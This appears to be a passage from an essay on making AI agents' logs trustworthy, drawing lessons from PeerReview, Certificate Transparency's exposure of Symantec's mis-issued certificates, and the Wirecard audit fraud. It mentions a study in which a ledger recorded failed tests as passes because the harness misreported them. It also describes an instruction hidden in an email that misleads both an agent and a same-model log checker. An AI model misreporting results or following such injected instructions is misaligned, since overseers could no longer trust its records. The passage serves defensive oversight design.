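Haeberlen and colleagues describe a version of PeerReview that needs fewer witnesses. In a network of 1,000 computers, a tenth of them faulty, each computer needs 100 witnesses to guarantee that at least one is honest. If each computer instead has six witnesses chosen at random, the chance that all six are faulty is one in a million. The chance of this happening to any computer in the network is about one in a thousand. If all the computers run the same flawed software, all six witnesses could be as likely to fail as a single witness.

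### Shared causes in AI record-keeping

The 5% is only an illustration, and nobody has a measured figure for AI logs. A firm can still look for common causes. For each record, it should write down who can change it, whose computers store it, who pays its keeper, which software writes it and where that software gets its information. If the same person, company, program or data source appears for every record, it could corrupt all of them.

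**Cloud suppliers.** If the wholesaler keeps the harness's log, the gateway's log and the checkpoints in one account at one cloud supplier, anyone who takes over the administrator's login can change all three. Separate accounts with different administrators would prevent that, but they would not protect against a fault at the supplier, so at least one checkpoint should be kept with a different company.

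**Commercial dependence.** A courier that earns most of its income from the wholesaler may not want to contradict it, and an auditor may not want to contradict a client whose contract it hopes to renew. There can be pressure even without a fee, as METR's worry about discouraging other companies showed. A record-keeper with many customers and a fixed-term contract can probably disagree more easily.

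If the same model runs the agent, summarises its actions for the log and later checks the log for problems, all three steps share the model's blind spots. An instruction hidden in an email could mislead the agent and then mislead the checker when it reads the same email in the log. A checker from another vendor reduces this risk, although the same instruction may still mislead both models. Fixed rules that match entries by identifier don't follow instructions in the text, so they should do the matching wherever possible.

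Two honest record-keepers that rely on the same third party can both copy its mistakes. In the *Hearsay* study, the ledger recorded failed tests as passes because the harness had reported them that way.

### Certificate Transparency

Public logs have already exposed faults that an organisation's own audit missed. When someone visits a website, the browser checks a digital certificate, which shows that the site is, say, google.com. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and issuing one to the wrong person could help an impostor pose as the website. Certificate Transparency is a system of public, append-only logs where anyone can look up the certificates issued for a domain.

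In January 2015, Google's Chrome browser began requiring "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks, to be logged. On 14 September that year, an authority owned by Symantec issued a pre-certificate (the version sent to the logs) for google.com that Google hadn't requested. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, report that Google found it through the logs, and that it appeared both in a log run by Google and in one run by another company, DigiCert. Symantec had issued it during internal testing. It was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to believe that users were at risk.

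Symantec then reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) says that Google found several more questionable certificates after a few minutes' work with the public logs. Symantec audited itself again and found another 164 certificates, covering 76 domains, which brought its count for existing domains to 187. It also found 2,458 certificates for domains that nobody had ever registered.

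The logs worked because the person searching them knew what should be there. Google could recognise a certificate for google.com that it hadn't requested, but the unregistered domains had no owners to spot certificates issued for them.

Browsers also gave authorities a reason to use the logs, but in 2015 Chrome's rule covered only some certificates. Sleevi writes that logging the others might have revealed the problem sooner. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all new certificates from 1 June 2016, or Chrome might warn users about them. It also asked for an outside auditor to check whether Symantec had protected its own audit logs from tampering.

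AI services could copy the rule that made certificate logging hard to avoid. The courier could refuse a booking unless the agent proved that its grant, perhaps encrypted, was in a public log. The wholesaler could then search that log for grants it had never approved. The search wouldn't reveal bookings with couriers that didn't enforce the rule, just as some certificates didn't have to be logged in 2015.

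### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, shows how an outside confirmation can fail. The company reported €1.9 billion in trust accounts at Asian banks, about a quarter of its balance sheet. On 18 June 2020, it announced that its auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), couldn't get enough evidence that the money was there. Wirecard's *Date for publication of annual and consolidated financial statements 2019 delayed* (2020) reported signs that the trustee or its banks had supplied false confirmations to deceive the auditor. Fortune (2020) reported that the two Philippine banks named in the affair, BDO and BPI, issued denials. On 22 June, Wirecard conceded in its *Statement of the Management Board about the current situation of the Company* (2020) that the balances probably didn't exist.

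EY nominally had evidence from outside Wirecard, but the way that evidence reached EY was the weak point. Kahn (2020), in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*, cites a *Financial Times* report that from 2016 to 2018 EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee to verify money supposedly held at OCBC Bank in Singapore. OCBC later said that neither had ever had such an account there. EY called the affair an elaborate fraud involving parties around the world and said that even very thorough audits might not uncover one like it.

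That may be true of a conspiracy that includes a bank's own staff, but asking OCBC directly should have exposed the missing Singapore account. The Italian food company Parmalat, which collapsed in 2003, had deceived its auditors in a similar way by giving them an address for the bank that belonged to one of Parmalat's lawyers. Brian Fox, who founded a company that handles bank confirmations electronically, told Kahn that auditors often use the contact details their client supplies and rarely check whether the person replying has authority to do so. Fox has a commercial interest in that argument, but the Parmalat case supports it. Fox also said some dishonest executives had deliberately chosen obscure banks outside his company's network.

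A court in Munich is still deciding who took part in the Wirecard fraud. finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) quotes the presiding judge as finding no sign that the business behind the supposed balances existed. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, denies guilt and says others diverted real profits without his knowledge. The verdict is due on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

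The PCAOB standard that requires direct contact with the outside party applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The SEC notes that the auditor should also choose which items to confirm. Someone checking AI logs should do the same. The wholesaler should find the courier's records department through its own contract or the courier's official website, choose the dates itself, and have the department send it the file directly. For expensive shipments, it should also compare the file with its bank's payment records and ask a few customers whether the parcels arrived.
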